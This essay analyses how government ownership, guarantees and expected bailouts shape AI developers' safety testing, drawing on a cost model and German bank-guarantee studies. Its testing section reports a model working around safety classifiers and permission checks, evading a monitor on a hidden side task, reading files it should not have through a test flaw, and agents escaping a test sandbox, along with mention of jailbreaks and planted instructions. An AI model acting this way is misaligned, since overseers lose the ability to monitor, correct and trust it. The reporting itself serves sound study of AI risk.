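# How government ownership and backing affect AI developers' safety testing before release

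## Forms of state involvement and the cost of testing

In pre-deployment testing, a developer examines a new AI model before outsiders can use it. Staff look for dangerous capabilities, misbehaviour and safeguards that fail under attack, and someone then decides whether to release the model and with what restrictions. Testing takes money and time from the developer, while much of the benefit goes to outsiders who never learn what harm it prevented.

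Governments affect that bargain by owning or backing AI developers. A state-owned developer is an organisation that builds AI models under government control, either as a public laboratory or through a majority of the shares. A state-backed developer is one that a government supports without controlling it, through a minority stake, loans, debt guarantees, contracts or the prospect of a government rescue.

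State shareholdings in AI companies are often small, even where outsiders assume state control. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) covers the 15 companies that the Chinese government has named "AI National Champions", including Baidu, Tencent and Huawei. State equity averaged 6.17%, and ten companies had none. The United States has meanwhile moved towards state shareholding. The Cato Institute, a think tank, counted 41 government stakes in private businesses, with most of the money in the chipmaker Intel (CBS News, *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*). The government may also take stakes in AI developers. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a 5% government share in each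 leading company.

### From public laboratory to government customer

The seven forms below run roughly from the strongest to the weakest. Statutes and contracts vary, so each row gives the usual arrangement.

| Form | Who appoints managers | Who takes profits | Who bears the developer's financial losses | Who can order a release | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public laboratory | The government | The government, if there are any | Taxpayers | The government | The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which builds the Falcon models |
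| Majority-owned company | A board that the government controls | The government and any other shareholders | Shareholders, up to what they invested; often the treasury after that | Managers, or the government through the board | China Mobile, a telecoms group |
| Minority stake | The board, where the state may have a seat | Mostly private shareholders | All shareholders, the state included, up to what they invested | Managers | Intel, in which the US government took about 10% |
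| Golden share | The board, subject to any veto | Almost entirely private shareholders | Almost entirely private shareholders | Managers; the government may be able to block | U.S. Steel, where the US government can veto some decisions |
| Explicit backstop | A private board | Private shareholders | Private parties up to a stated point, taxpayers beyond it | Managers | US terrorism insurance, where the Treasury shares insurers' losses above a set level |
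| Implicit guarantee | A private board | Private shareholders | Shareholders first, then lenders, or taxpayers if the rescue comes | Managers | Large US banks before the rescue of 2008 |
| Dependence on state contracts | A private board | Private shareholders | Private shareholders and lenders | Managers, with an eye on their main customer | Lockheed Martin, which sells mainly to the US government |

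A backstop is an explicit government promise to cover losses or debts beyond a stated point. An implicit guarantee is a rescue that managers, lenders or investors expect even though no law promises it. An implicit guarantee needs no advance vote and costs the government nothing until it pays for a rescue.

A golden share gives a government a veto over certain company decisions, whatever its financial stake. According to Cheng and Lim, a state body in China often holds just 1% of a company and can veto executive appointments or the direction of investment. If the share's terms covered model releases, a government with a golden share in an AI developer could block a release that worried it or withhold consent until the company had run more tests, but the veto would not let it order the company to release a model early.

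One company can also fit several rows. A subsidiary of China Mobile owns part of iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company, and has a nominee on its board. The subsidiary also signed a cooperation agreement with iFlytek covering voice technology and customer support, so the same state group is both investor and business partner. The US Department of Energy agreed to defer loan payments from the mining company Lithium Americas and received warrants, which are rights to buy shares, for 5% of the company, making the department a creditor with a claim on future profits.

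A government can influence a model's release without owning shares in the developer. In June 2026, OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request and first gave access to a small group of vetted partners, according to The Straits Times article *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. Earlier that month, the government had ordered Anthropic, another American developer, to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models.

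### What the testers do

Developers often publish a system card with a new model, a document that reports how they tested it and what they found. One example is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable is for general use, while Mythos has looser restrictions and is for vetted users. Anthropic evaluated the model in seven areas, some of which concern ordinary performance rather than safety.

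Dangerous-capability evaluations test how far a version of the model with its refusals removed can help with, say, a biological weapon or a computer intrusion. For biology and chemistry, Anthropic convened panels of experts, who worked through attack scenarios with the model and scored its help from 0, nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search, to 4, the insight of a world-leading specialist. The biologists' median score was 2. Two of the chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and another gave it 0. Someone has to turn such varied scores into an overall judgement. Anthropic concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic training make a known weapon but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one.

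Testers also attack the safeguards. They write jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse, and they plant hostile instructions in web pages or files that the model will read. OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra describes a programme in which staff and outsiders look for jailbreaks and the company then fixes the weaknesses they find.

Alignment tests examine how a model behaves when nobody has asked it to misbehave. Anthropic ran an automated audit of the model's conduct and monitored its own staff's use of it. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, the model worked around a safety classifier or a broken permission check, usually to finish its task. Another test measured whether the model could carry out a hidden side task without a monitoring system detecting it. It succeeded in 22% of attempts in one setting. Anthropic read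 this result, together with others, as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

Anthropic did most of this testing itself. It also brought in outside evaluators and used their findings in its risk assessment and its decision to launch. One evaluator saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have accessed. Anthropic, which had built the model, rated the incident as low severity itself and made the final decision to release the model in its two forms.

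### What testing costs

The direct costs of testing are people's time and computing. In one Anthropic exercise, five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to devise a defence against an engineered crop disease, and independent experts graded the plans. The biologists' time alone could total 80 hours. Cyber tests rely more on computing. One benchmark of 41 browser vulnerabilities took 410 runs. Another, ExploitGym, has 869 targets and allows the model up to six hours on each, so a single pass could take about 5,200 hours of running time, spread over many machines.

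These sums are probably small beside the cost of training such a model. Delay is likely to matter more, because a finished model earns nothing until it is released, while rivals keep selling theirs. A US executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers offer their most advanced models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. When OpenAI held back GPT-5.6, Altman objected to the government choosing the customers, not to extensive testing.

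Testing may also produce an unwelcome result. Sometimes the only consequence is a worse product. Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 to have the strongest cyber capabilities of any model it had released, so it fitted the public version, Fable 5.1, with filters that pass most suspect requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says Fable 5.1 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. The filters also block some harmless work. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several other companies similarly added safeguards to their 2025 models after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

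A worse result can stop the model altogether. OpenAI now requires an alignment evaluation before its own staff may use Astra or similar models, and the evaluation can block that use. A developer whose model is stopped has already paid for the training and loses all the income it expected from the model. Fear of such a result gives a developer some reason not to test for it, but the developer also has a reason to test, since a harmful release could lose it customers, expose it to lawsuits and perhaps end its right to operate.

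Developers still largely choose how much to test. Anthropic may leave out its most laborious studies for models that do not advance the frontier, including uplift trials, which compare what people can do with and without the model. Its reason, that such studies are unlikely to change the risk assessment, is sensible, but Anthropic decides when it applies. California and the European Union have begun to impose duties in this area, and Anthropic maintains a compliance framework for both, but Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that most risk management in the industry was still voluntary. They also found that reliable testing had become harder, because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the evaluations. A clean result is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it used to be, and a developer that wants the same assurance has to spend more on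 testing.

### Who loses, and who decides

When safety testing is voluntary and increasingly expensive, how much a developer does depends a good deal on what the person in charge stands to lose. Limited liability already weakens that stake in any company, because owners can lose no more than they invested, and harm beyond the firm's assets falls on others. A developer with $10 billion in assets whose model does $100 billion of damage can pay for at most a tenth of it.

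State support can weaken the stake further. Economists use the term moral hazard for taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. A bank whose lenders trust the state to repay them can make riskier loans without paying much more to borrow. The soft budget constraint is a related idea from the Hungarian economist János Kornai, who studied state enterprises in socialist economies. A firm there that overspent could count on a subsidy, a tax concession or another loan, so its losses did not limit what it did.

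Neither idea settles whether a state-owned developer will test too little. A laboratory that does not depend on sales can afford to delay a model for three months, and its managers may gain nothing from an early release while risking their jobs if it goes wrong. A soft budget could then pay for more testing, but it could also keep a careless laboratory open for years, since losing customers would not close it. A government also has a reason for caution that private shareholders lack, because it answers to the citizens whom a bad release would hurt and pays for much of the repair. Its officials may not act on that reason, particularly if they also want a national success by a certain date.

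For each of these arrangements, the main questions are who loses if a poorly tested model causes harm, and whether that person decides how much to test. There is little direct evidence on AI developers. Cheng and Lim map the channels of state influence in China but do not measure its results, and a system card records one company's tests, not what the company would have done under another owner. Most empirical research on ownership and rescue comes from older industries such as banking, electricity and nuclear power, and it applies to AI only to the extent that the incentives are similar.

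The sole owner of a small firm usually also runs it and bears its losses, up to the limit of liability. State involvement can separate these roles. A government with a 1% golden share may be able to veto a company's most important decisions, yet it loses almost nothing if the company fails. If it instead holds a 10% stake without a board seat, it shares in the losses but has no vote on the testing budget. Even in a public laboratory, which the state owns, controls and funds, the official who presses for an early release does not personally bear the losses. The roles are furthest apart under an implicit guarantee, because taxpayers may have to cover a developer's losses even though they hold no shares in it and were not consulted about the release.

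## How an expected rescue changes spending on testing

Suppose a developer is about to release an AI model that could cause one very serious accident. More testing makes the accident less likely, but at some point the developer will stop, probably sooner if it expects the government to pay for part of the damage. A short calculation shows roughly how much sooner, and when state support would lead to more testing instead.

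### The developer's calculation

The calculation needs four quantities:

- t is what the developer spends on testing, including the income it loses while the model waits.
- p₀ is the probability of the accident if the developer does no testing.
- k measures how expensive safety is: every k dollars of testing cut the remaining probability by about 63%.
- L is the loss that the developer itself would bear if the accident happened.

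After t dollars of testing, the probability of an accident is p(t) = p₀·exp(−t/k). This form assumes diminishing returns, which seems reasonable for a search for faults. If k is $50 million and p₀, the probability before testing, is 2%, the first $50 million of testing lowers the probability to 0.74% and the next $50 million lowers it to 0.27%.

The developer wants to minimise its testing bill plus its expected loss, t + p(t)·L. It should keep testing for as long as another dollar lowers the expected loss by more than a dollar. That stops being true where (p₀·L/k)·exp(−t/k) = 1, which rearranges to

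t = k·ln(p₀·L/k).

If the formula gives a negative number, the first dollar of testing is not worth spending, so the developer does none. Otherwise, the probability that remains after testing is k/L, so a developer with half as much to lose accepts twice the risk.

The illustrative figures below are not estimates for any real developer. They are based on a p₀ of 2%, a k of $50 million and an accident that would do $100 billion of harm to society.

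| Who bears the harm | Developer's loss (L) | Spending on testing | Remaining chance of an accident | Expected harm to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer bears all of it | $100bn | $184m | 0.05% | $50m |
| Limited liability: the developer loses $20bn, and the rest falls on others | $20bn | $104m | 0.25% | $250m |
| Limited liability, and a guarantee covers half of the developer's loss | $10bn | $69m | 0.5% | $500m |
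| Limited liability, and a guarantee covers 90% of the developer's loss | $2bn | $0 | 2% | $2bn |

Limited liability cuts spending on testing by about $80 million even without government backing. A government guarantee for half of the developer's remaining loss cuts it by another $35 million, which raises the expected harm to society by $250 million.

The 90% guarantee has a much larger effect, because the developer then stops testing altogether. With only $2 billion of its own at stake, the first dollar it spent on testing would lower its expected loss by only 80 cents. The developer stops testing when its own share of the loss falls below k/p₀, here $2.5 billion, so any guarantee above 87.5% gives the same result. Stopping here means spending nothing on tests aimed at this particular accident. A real developer would still run the tests that the law requires and those it needs to sell a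 working product.

An implicit guarantee can have the same effect as a written one. A developer that thinks it has a 50% chance of a full rescue, and cares only about average outcomes, has the same expected loss as one with a firm promise to cover half its losses, so it also spends $69 million on testing. It may be wrong about its chances of rescue, but it sets the testing budget before it finds out.

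The results depend heavily on p₀ and k, which nobody knows well. Models that detect tests, for instance, make k higher. If k were $200 million, a developer with $20 billion to lose would spend $139 million on testing and still leave a 1% chance of an accident, and a guarantee covering half of its loss would be enough to end testing. If k stayed at $50 million but the developer estimated the initial chance of an accident at only 0.2%, limited liability alone would end testing, so the guarantee would change nothing. A guarantee can therefore reduce testing only if the developer believes the danger is large enough to test for without one.

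### When state support increases testing

Anything that raises L also raises testing, and state support can raise L, for example by increasing franchise value, the future profit that a firm or its managers would lose if the firm failed or lost its licence. *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking* (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2010) describes how this works in banking. Lenders accept lower interest from a bank that the government guarantees, which makes the bank more profitable while it survives. The bank has more to lose from a failure, and so more reason to be careful. But the guarantee also makes lenders monitor the bank less closely, and theory does not settle which effect is larger.

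Suppose that the guarantee in the example covers half of the developer's $20 billion loss but also lowers its borrowing costs, which adds $15 billion to the value of its future profits. If an accident would end those profits, the developer has $25 billion at stake and spends $115 million on testing, compared with $104 million without a guarantee. If cheaper borrowing adds only $5 billion, the developer has $15 billion at stake and spends $90 million. The two effects cancel when cheaper borrowing adds $10 billion, the same amount that the guarantee covers.

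Franchise value, the profits a developer expects from staying in business, gives it a reason to test carefully only if an accident would end those profits. If the government would keep the developer in business afterwards, with its customers and its cheap loans, the profits are not at risk, so they give it no reason to take care. Support would therefore encourage testing most if it were generous to a developer that has had no accident and stopped after one.

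State support may also encourage testing at a developer that is close to failure. A company with two months of cash left has almost nothing to lose from an accident, and releasing an untested model may be its only chance of survival. New government money gives the company a future to protect, and so a reason to test, provided that its owners and managers would lose that future if an accident happened.

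The effect of a rescue also depends on whom it protects. Suppose $12 billion of the developer's $20 billion comes from shareholders and $8 billion from lenders. If the lenders follow its testing closely and charge more interest when it is poor, the developer has to take their losses into account as well as its own, and it spends $104 million on testing. If the government then promises to repay the lenders but not the shareholders, the lenders stop following the testing, L falls to $12 billion and spending on testing falls to $78 million. That is still far more than the zero it would spend if the government promised to rescue everyone. But if the lenders never understood the testing, the developer was already spending $78 million, and a promise to repay only them does not change that. A chief executive who expects to lose their job in any rescue also has a personal reason for caution, even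 if the shareholders keep everything.

A state that owns the developer also has its citizens' losses to consider. If the whole $100 billion of harm fell at home and the government took all of it into account, it would want $184 million of testing. Some of the harm from a cyberattack or an engineered disease would probably fall on other countries. If 60% fell abroad and the government ignored it, it would want $139 million of testing, still more than a private owner with $20 billion to lose would spend. The state would want less testing than that private owner only if less than a fifth of the harm fell at home.

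The laboratory's managers have far less at stake than the state does. The calculation leaves out some of the government's reasons to release a model early, such as the benefit to patients of a better medical system.

### Why a promise not to rescue is hard to keep

If expected rescues reduce testing, the government could respond by announcing that it will never pay for one, but it would have to keep that promise after an accident, when the promise is no longer useful.

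Suppose an accident leaves a developer needing $10 billion to stay open. Closing it would cost the country $30 billion, because hospitals, ministries and thousands of firms depend on its models. Before the accident, the government does best to say that it will refuse a rescue. If the developer believes this, it will test more and may never need one. After the accident, refusing can't change how much the developer tested. The government can pay $10 billion or let the country lose $30 billion, and it will probably pay. The developer can work this out in advance, so it does not believe the government will refuse.

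The economists Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin explained the soft budget constraint along these lines. A firm's backers would not have funded it had they known how it would turn out, but once they have put money in, a second payment is cheaper than walking away. The problem is worse for a government than for most lenders because a treasury can nearly always borrow more, so its refusal is less convincing than that of a small bank with no money left to lend.

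A government that expects many such cases might let the first developer fail as a warning to the others. But the ministers who refused a rescue would face the closures and angry customers, while much of the benefit would come after they left office.

A government can also make its refusal to rescue a developer more believable by reducing what the refusal would cost. If a competitor could take over the failed developer's models and keep them running within days, closure might cost less than the $10 billion rescue, and the government would have no reason to pay. AI developers may be easier to replace than banks, since another company with enough computing power could run a copy of the same model. The next section covers whether investors do expect rescues in this industry.

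### What German savings banks did without their guarantee

Much of the evidence on guarantees comes from banking, and it is mixed. Gropp and colleagues list several earlier studies in which large banks, which might expect a rescue, took more risk than small ones. They also cite De Nicoló and Loukoianova, who found in 2007 that public banks did not appear to follow riskier strategies than private ones. Most such studies compare banks or countries that may differ in many ways besides the guarantee.

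Germany offers a cleaner test, because its public banks lost their guarantees in 2001 but kept the same owners. Local governments own the savings banks, which take deposits and lend to households and small firms in one area. The Landesbanken are larger regional banks owned by the federal states and the savings banks. They lend to bigger companies and raise money by selling bonds. Before 2001, the state guaranteed the debts of both and had to keep them supplied with capital, so a savings bank could not technically become insolvent.

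Commercial banks had complained that this was an unfair subsidy. Gropp and colleagues attribute the end of the guarantees to a European court decision, while *Government Guarantees and Bank Risk Taking Incentives* (Fischer, Hainz and colleagues, 2014) describes a surprise compromise with the European Commission on 17 July 2001. In both accounts, the pressure came from outside and no banking crisis had prompted it, which makes it easier to attribute later changes in the banks' behaviour to the loss of the guarantees. The state still covered new debts that the banks took on before July 2005 if they fell due by the end of 2015.

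Gropp and colleagues used the financial accounts of 87,702 business customers of 452 savings banks from 1996 to 2006 to calculate each customer's Z-score. This score combines items such as profits, debts and sales into one figure, and a higher score means a safer borrower. They did not use the banks' own risk ratings because a bank might have revised these after losing its guarantee. Borrowers should have become safer after the guarantee ended if it had mainly encouraged risk, and riskier if it had mainly protected franchise value.

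Gropp and colleagues found that the savings banks' borrowers became safer, with the average Z-score rising by 7.5% after adjusting for local conditions. The banks cut off their riskiest borrowers and became stricter with existing customers, and even more so with new ones. The average loan shrank by about €100,000, or 17%. The remaining customers paid interest rates 0.46 percentage points higher, although they were safer than before.

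Several checks support the view that the loss of the guarantee caused this. Germany had a recession in 2002 and 2003, which should have made the average borrower riskier. Savings banks that had taken more risk under the guarantee changed the most. Risk rose over the same period in a comparison group of 877 German banks that had not lost a guarantee, although Gropp and colleagues had no data on those banks' individual borrowers and measured risk from the banks' own profits and capital instead. The savings banks later joined a stricter scheme for supporting one another, but their lending had already changed before the scheme was announced.

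*Abolishing Public Guarantees in the Absence of Market Discipline* (Körner and Schnabel, 2013) finds instead that the savings banks took more risk after 2001. In their account, the Landesbanken had to pay more to borrow and passed some of the cost on to the savings banks through their shared network. This lowered the savings banks' franchise value, and they became less careful. A short account of the Gropp study on VoxEU reports nearly the opposite pattern, in which savings banks tied to a riskier Landesbank reduced their risk by more. The two studies cannot both be right about the savings banks as a whole. Gropp and colleagues have detailed data on borrowers and a comparison group, which makes their result persuasive, but the disagreement is a reason not to rely on it too heavily.

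It is also somewhat unclear why the savings banks changed. Gropp and colleagues emphasize pressure from lenders, but they find only a small increase, from 45 to 51 basis points around the announcement, in the extra interest that savings-bank bonds paid over safe government debt. These banks also got about 60% of their funding from customers' deposits, which remained insured. Managers and local governments may also have been reacting to the fact that their bank could now fail.

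### The Landesbanken during the transition

The Landesbanken depended much more on bonds, so the guarantee was worth more to them. In July 2001 they learned that they would lose it, which immediately reduced their expected future profits. But they could still issue state-guaranteed bonds for the next four years, and the buyers of those bonds had little reason to care how the banks used the money. Fischer and colleagues use this period to study the loss of franchise value almost on its own.

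The researchers examined 1,578 loans, nearly all of them made jointly by several banks, to German companies between 1997 and 2008. Before July 2001, the Landesbanken's borrowers were about as risky as those of other banks and paid similar rates. Afterwards, the Landesbanken's borrowers became riskier, with their Z-scores falling by 0.52 relative to those of other banks' borrowers. Despite the higher risk, the Landesbanken charged 27 to 66 basis points less than their competitors, depending on what else the researchers took into account.

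The change was greatest at the Landesbanken that stood to lose the most. Fischer and colleagues measured this loss by how far each bank's credit rating fell when the guarantee ended in 2005. They found that the banks whose ratings fell the most, by four grades or more, had moved further than the rest towards riskier borrowers and lower interest rates. These banks also sold the most bonds before the guarantee ended. Sachsen LB, the Landesbank of Saxony, issued almost 16 times as much public debt in the four transition years as in the two years before.

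Some of the money apparently went into American mortgages. In 2004 Sachsen LB set up an investment vehicle called Ormond Quay, which by July 2007 held about $11.4 billion of assets, mostly backed by mortgages. The vehicle's own capital funded only 0.3% of those assets, and Sachsen LB guaranteed the rest. By the end of 2006 the bank's exposure to vehicles of this kind equaled 37% of its total assets. Rescues of the Landesbanken began in 2007.

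The testing calculation can produce the same sequence. For example, a developer whose guarantee covers half of a $20 billion loss, and whose franchise value is another $10 billion, would have $20 billion at stake and spend $104 million on testing. Suppose the government then announces that the guarantee will end in four years, and the developer's franchise value immediately falls to $5 billion. For those four years the developer has only $15 billion at stake, and it cuts testing to $90 million. Once the guarantee ends, it bears the whole loss and has $25 billion at stake, so it raises testing to $115 million. Withdrawing government support might therefore reduce testing for some time before increasing it. Fischer and colleagues conclude that governments should not allow long transition periods.

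They found that the Landesbanken still offered unusually low rates after July 2005, when the formal guarantee no longer covered new debt. One reason may be that the banks still held so much money from earlier bond sales. Another may be that they could still expect state support, because they were state-owned and relatively large. Fischer and colleagues describe the reform as replacing an explicit guarantee with a weaker implicit one, and those who expected a rescue turned out to be right. The savings banks responded very differently, perhaps partly because they were small enough for the government to let one fail.

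The Landesbank study covers only eight banks, and its later years overlap with the financial crisis, although the results are the same when the data end in July 2007. It is good evidence that losing franchise value can make a protected bank reckless, but weaker evidence of how the Landesbanken would have behaved if their guarantee had ended immediately and permanently.

### From bad loans to accidents

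A bank that makes a risky loan and a developer that releases a poorly tested model both take a gain now at the risk of a loss later. The German evidence suggests that managers of public institutions respond to changes in that possible loss, whether the changes have already happened or are only expected. The same is probably true of AI developers. But the sizes of the German effects, such as the 17% cut in the average loan, do not indicate how much a developer would change its testing budget.

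The comparison with banks may be weakest on the role of lenders. A bank's creditors can look at its capital, profits and past losses. There is no similar figure for the chance that a new AI model will cause a disaster, and even the specialists who tested one of Anthropic's models disagreed about how dangerous it was. If lenders cannot judge testing, they will not reward it, and a guarantee for lenders does less harm than in banking because it removes little pressure. Taking the guarantee away would also do less good.

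Another difference is that most of the loss from a bad loan falls on the bank, its owners and its creditors, while much of the harm from an AI accident would fall on people with no connection to the developer. In the example, ending every guarantee would at best bring spending on testing back to $104 million, while a developer that bore the full cost of the harm would spend $184 million. Closing the remaining gap would take regulation, or an arrangement that makes the developer pay for more of the harm.

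Banks also find out fairly quickly whether their standards are too low, because borrowers default every year. A developer might release ten models with inadequate testing and see no accident, and its managers could reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the tests they had skipped were unnecessary. This could happen with or without a guarantee, but it means that a guarantee's effect on testing could go unnoticed for years.

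Rescues of banks and AI developers can also differ in what the government agrees to cover. Banks fail mainly because of bad loans, so a promise to save a bank is more or less a promise to cover the results of its risk-taking. An AI developer can fail for reasons unrelated to safety, such as borrowing too much for data centres. A government could guarantee those debts and still leave the developer to pay for any accident. That support would leave most of L in place, and it might increase testing if it relieved a developer that was short of money and in a hurry. The effect would disappear if everyone assumed that a government with so much invested would pay for the accident as well.

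Support for one developer can also affect its competitors. Fischer and colleagues cite a study by Gropp, Hakenes and Schnabel, which found that likely bailouts increased risk-taking at the competitors of protected banks, but not at the protected banks themselves. Similarly, a developer with cheap state-backed loans could undercut an unsupported one. The unsupported developer would then have lower future profits to protect and, by the reasoning above, would spend less on testing.

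## Whether AI companies can expect a rescue

The prospect of a rescue can weaken testing only if developers believe in it. As of December 2026, developers in the United States have some reason to expect government help in a financial crash, but less reason to expect it after one of their models causes a disaster. The government has not formally promised help in either case, so both expectations depend on what officials have said and done so far and on guesses about a future emergency.

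### Financial collapse and liability for harm

If a model helped someone shut down a power grid and the victims sued, a government that compensated them or blocked their lawsuits would spare the developer part of the loss that testing is meant to prevent. By contrast, a promise to save a developer that had borrowed too much for data centres would not in itself make testing less worthwhile.

Rescue from financial collapse can still matter, because an accident can cause the collapse. Customers may leave a developer whose model has done serious harm, and lenders may refuse to renew its loans, years before any court awards damages. If the damages eventually came to $5 billion and the lost business to $15 billion, a government could cover most of the developer's loss by replacing the loans and signing a few large contracts, while leaving its liability for damages unchanged. A government that had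 already lent the developer money would also have a reason to protect it from lawsuits, since a ruinous judgment could leave the developer unable to repay.

Some critics define "bailout" more broadly. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026), in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, borrow the law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, such as cash and credit guarantees, and covert ones, such as looser regulation, tax relief or protection from competition. They count a bill to help companies build data centres, which the Senate approved in November 2026, as a covert bailout. But the bill would benefit healthy developers as much as failing ones. The effect on testing depends on whether a developer must be in trouble to get the help. Support that goes to every developer adds to the profits each could lose after an accident, which if anything gives them a reason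 to take more care.

### Trout's two conditions

The legal scholar Cristian Trout has examined when a government would rescue AI developers after an accident. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) uses the term "charity hazard" for the carelessness that results when people expect public help after a disaster without having paid for it. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund this research.

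Trout gives two conditions for charity hazard among AI developers. An accident must be large enough to force an emergency government response, and the government must see the industry as important enough to the economy or national security to prop up after the shock.

He considers the size condition met as long as nobody can rule out catastrophes such as a biological attack with AI help, or AI agents that disable critical infrastructure. This shows that such an accident is possible, but not that it is likely. The incidents of 2026 were much smaller. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment over the summer and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI did not need a rescue afterwards.

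A large developer could pay for quite a serious accident itself. Senator Bernie Sanders said that Anthropic's value passed $2 trillion around its stock-market debut in November 2026, before falling by more than a quarter (quoted in Common Dreams, 2026). A company worth that much could meet a $20 billion claim by selling new shares, unless the accident had already destroyed most of its value. Any implicit guarantee therefore probably covers only the very largest accidents. Tests for biological and cyber capabilities are meant to prevent those accidents, so the guarantee would discourage the most important testing without affecting routine testing.

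In 2025, Trout thought the government was increasingly likely to see the AI industry as too important to lose. Officials have since given him more reason to think so. On 20 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called America's AI laboratories "our shield" against foreign AI, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026).

David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, ruled out a federal bailout in November 2025, arguing that each AI company is replaceable even if the industry is vital. The country had at least five major developers of frontier models, he wrote, and "If one fails, others will take its place", according to CNA's *White House AI czar rules out federal bailout for the sector*. The argument is good if a single developer gets into trouble, because its customers can move to a rival, but much weaker if several fail together. An accident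 might frighten customers away from all similar models, or a financial crash might hit companies that have invested in one another. Horowitz reports in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem* that the International Monetary Fund counted 14 deals since 2023 in which AI companies and their suppliers or customers financed each other, with about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt. Sacks has also left his post, so his statement does not bind those now in charge.

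Even where both conditions hold, the government might help without bailing out the company. Trout points out that it could contain the damage, pay relief to victims, or offer the developer favourable loans and contracts to help it recover. He took what he calls a cursory look at the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 and found little charity towards the companies responsible. They relied on the government's emergency services and money, but may have repaid the full cost. If an AI developer likewise expected to repay the government, emergency help would do little to reduce its incentive to test.

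### Backlash instead of a bailout

Trout also argues that a bad accident may turn the public and regulators against the industry, and that the more likely this backlash is, the less likely a bailout becomes. His example is nuclear power. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 slowed the growth of the American industry and damaged its profits. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years. A developer that expects such a backlash has more to lose from an accident than the damages alone, so it should test more.

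But governments can do both, and Trout calls the two outcomes mutually exclusive only "to an extent". Japan kept its reactors closed and also put public money into Tokyo Electric Power, the owner of the Fukushima plant, so that the company could survive and keep compensating victims.

A backlash also hurts the whole industry, including developers that tested carefully. Suppose one of five developers causes an accident through carelessness, and new restrictions then cost each of the five $10 billion. The careless developer has caused $50 billion in losses but bears only a fifth of them. Trout describes this as a free-rider problem. Because each developer bears only part of the losses it causes, fear of a backlash increases testing by less than the total losses would suggest.

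### The backstop remark and the national champions

Most talk of federal support has been about paying for construction. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said the company would need the government as a "backstop", according to Blaze Media's *OpenAI wants to make its losses public property* (2026), an opinion column hostile to the company. She later denied that OpenAI was seeking a bailout. The column also cites a letter in which OpenAI urged the White House science office to provide "grants, cost-sharing agreements, loans, or loan guarantees" for AI infrastructure.

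The letter is better evidence than the remark, because it was a considered request and Friar did not withdraw it in her denial. OpenAI asked for an open programme of support, which the government could limit and charge for, and did not ask the government to pay for accidents. The letter suggests that OpenAI wanted the government to share the financial risk of building data centres, but it is much weaker evidence that managers expected public money after a disaster.

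A year later, the administration was preparing to name more than two dozen American firms as AI "national champions", including OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft*. The programme is meant to increase exports, though the label sounds like a promise of protection. According to its website, the Commerce Department offers the chosen companies faster export licences, support for their overseas operations and access to federal financing. If a company borrowed from the government under the scheme and then failed, the government would lose money, which gives lenders some reason to expect help. But the list is too long for lenders to tell which companies the government would save.

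### The Nvidia intervention

The administration went further for Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips. On 11 November 2026, Nvidia's board accepted the resignation of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, over an affair that had raised national security questions. On 17 November the chairman said the directors did not intend to bring him back, but on 22 November they voted unanimously to reinstate him. IBTimes UK's *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call* cites the company's filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission for the dates of the resignation and the vote.

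President Trump had called publicly for Huang's return, and Vice President Vance had made the case to the board, according to an anonymous source in Times Leader's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," Trump told CNBC. Nvidia confirmed that its board had received input from senior officials but did not describe it as pressure.

The company had lost $1.5 trillion in market value by the Friday before Huang's return and regained $952 billion on the Monday, according to Financial Times figures reported by Common Dreams. Common Dreams also quotes an Axios reporter who called the intervention "a de facto bailout of the AI industry". A source told Axios that people close to the president had thought of it the same way.

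The episode is weak evidence that AI developers have a government guarantee. Nvidia mainly sells chips, was not close to bankruptcy, and received no public money. Trump also had personal reasons to act. Huang is a friend, and Trump's Nvidia shares gained up to $15 million that Monday. A developer whose chief executive was on worse terms with the White House could not count on the same treatment.

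The intervention suggests that a large fall in AI share prices can bring a response from the White House within days. It also gives managers less reason to fear losing their jobs in a rescue, because the government's help at Nvidia consisted of getting the chief executive his job back. The protection was incomplete, since several congressional committees kept investigating.

### Who pays after an attack by an AI model

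Officials have mostly said that developers should bear liability. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Bessent and Sacks have both argued that existing liability law would work better than new safety rules. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, Trump's AI task force warned developers that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility".

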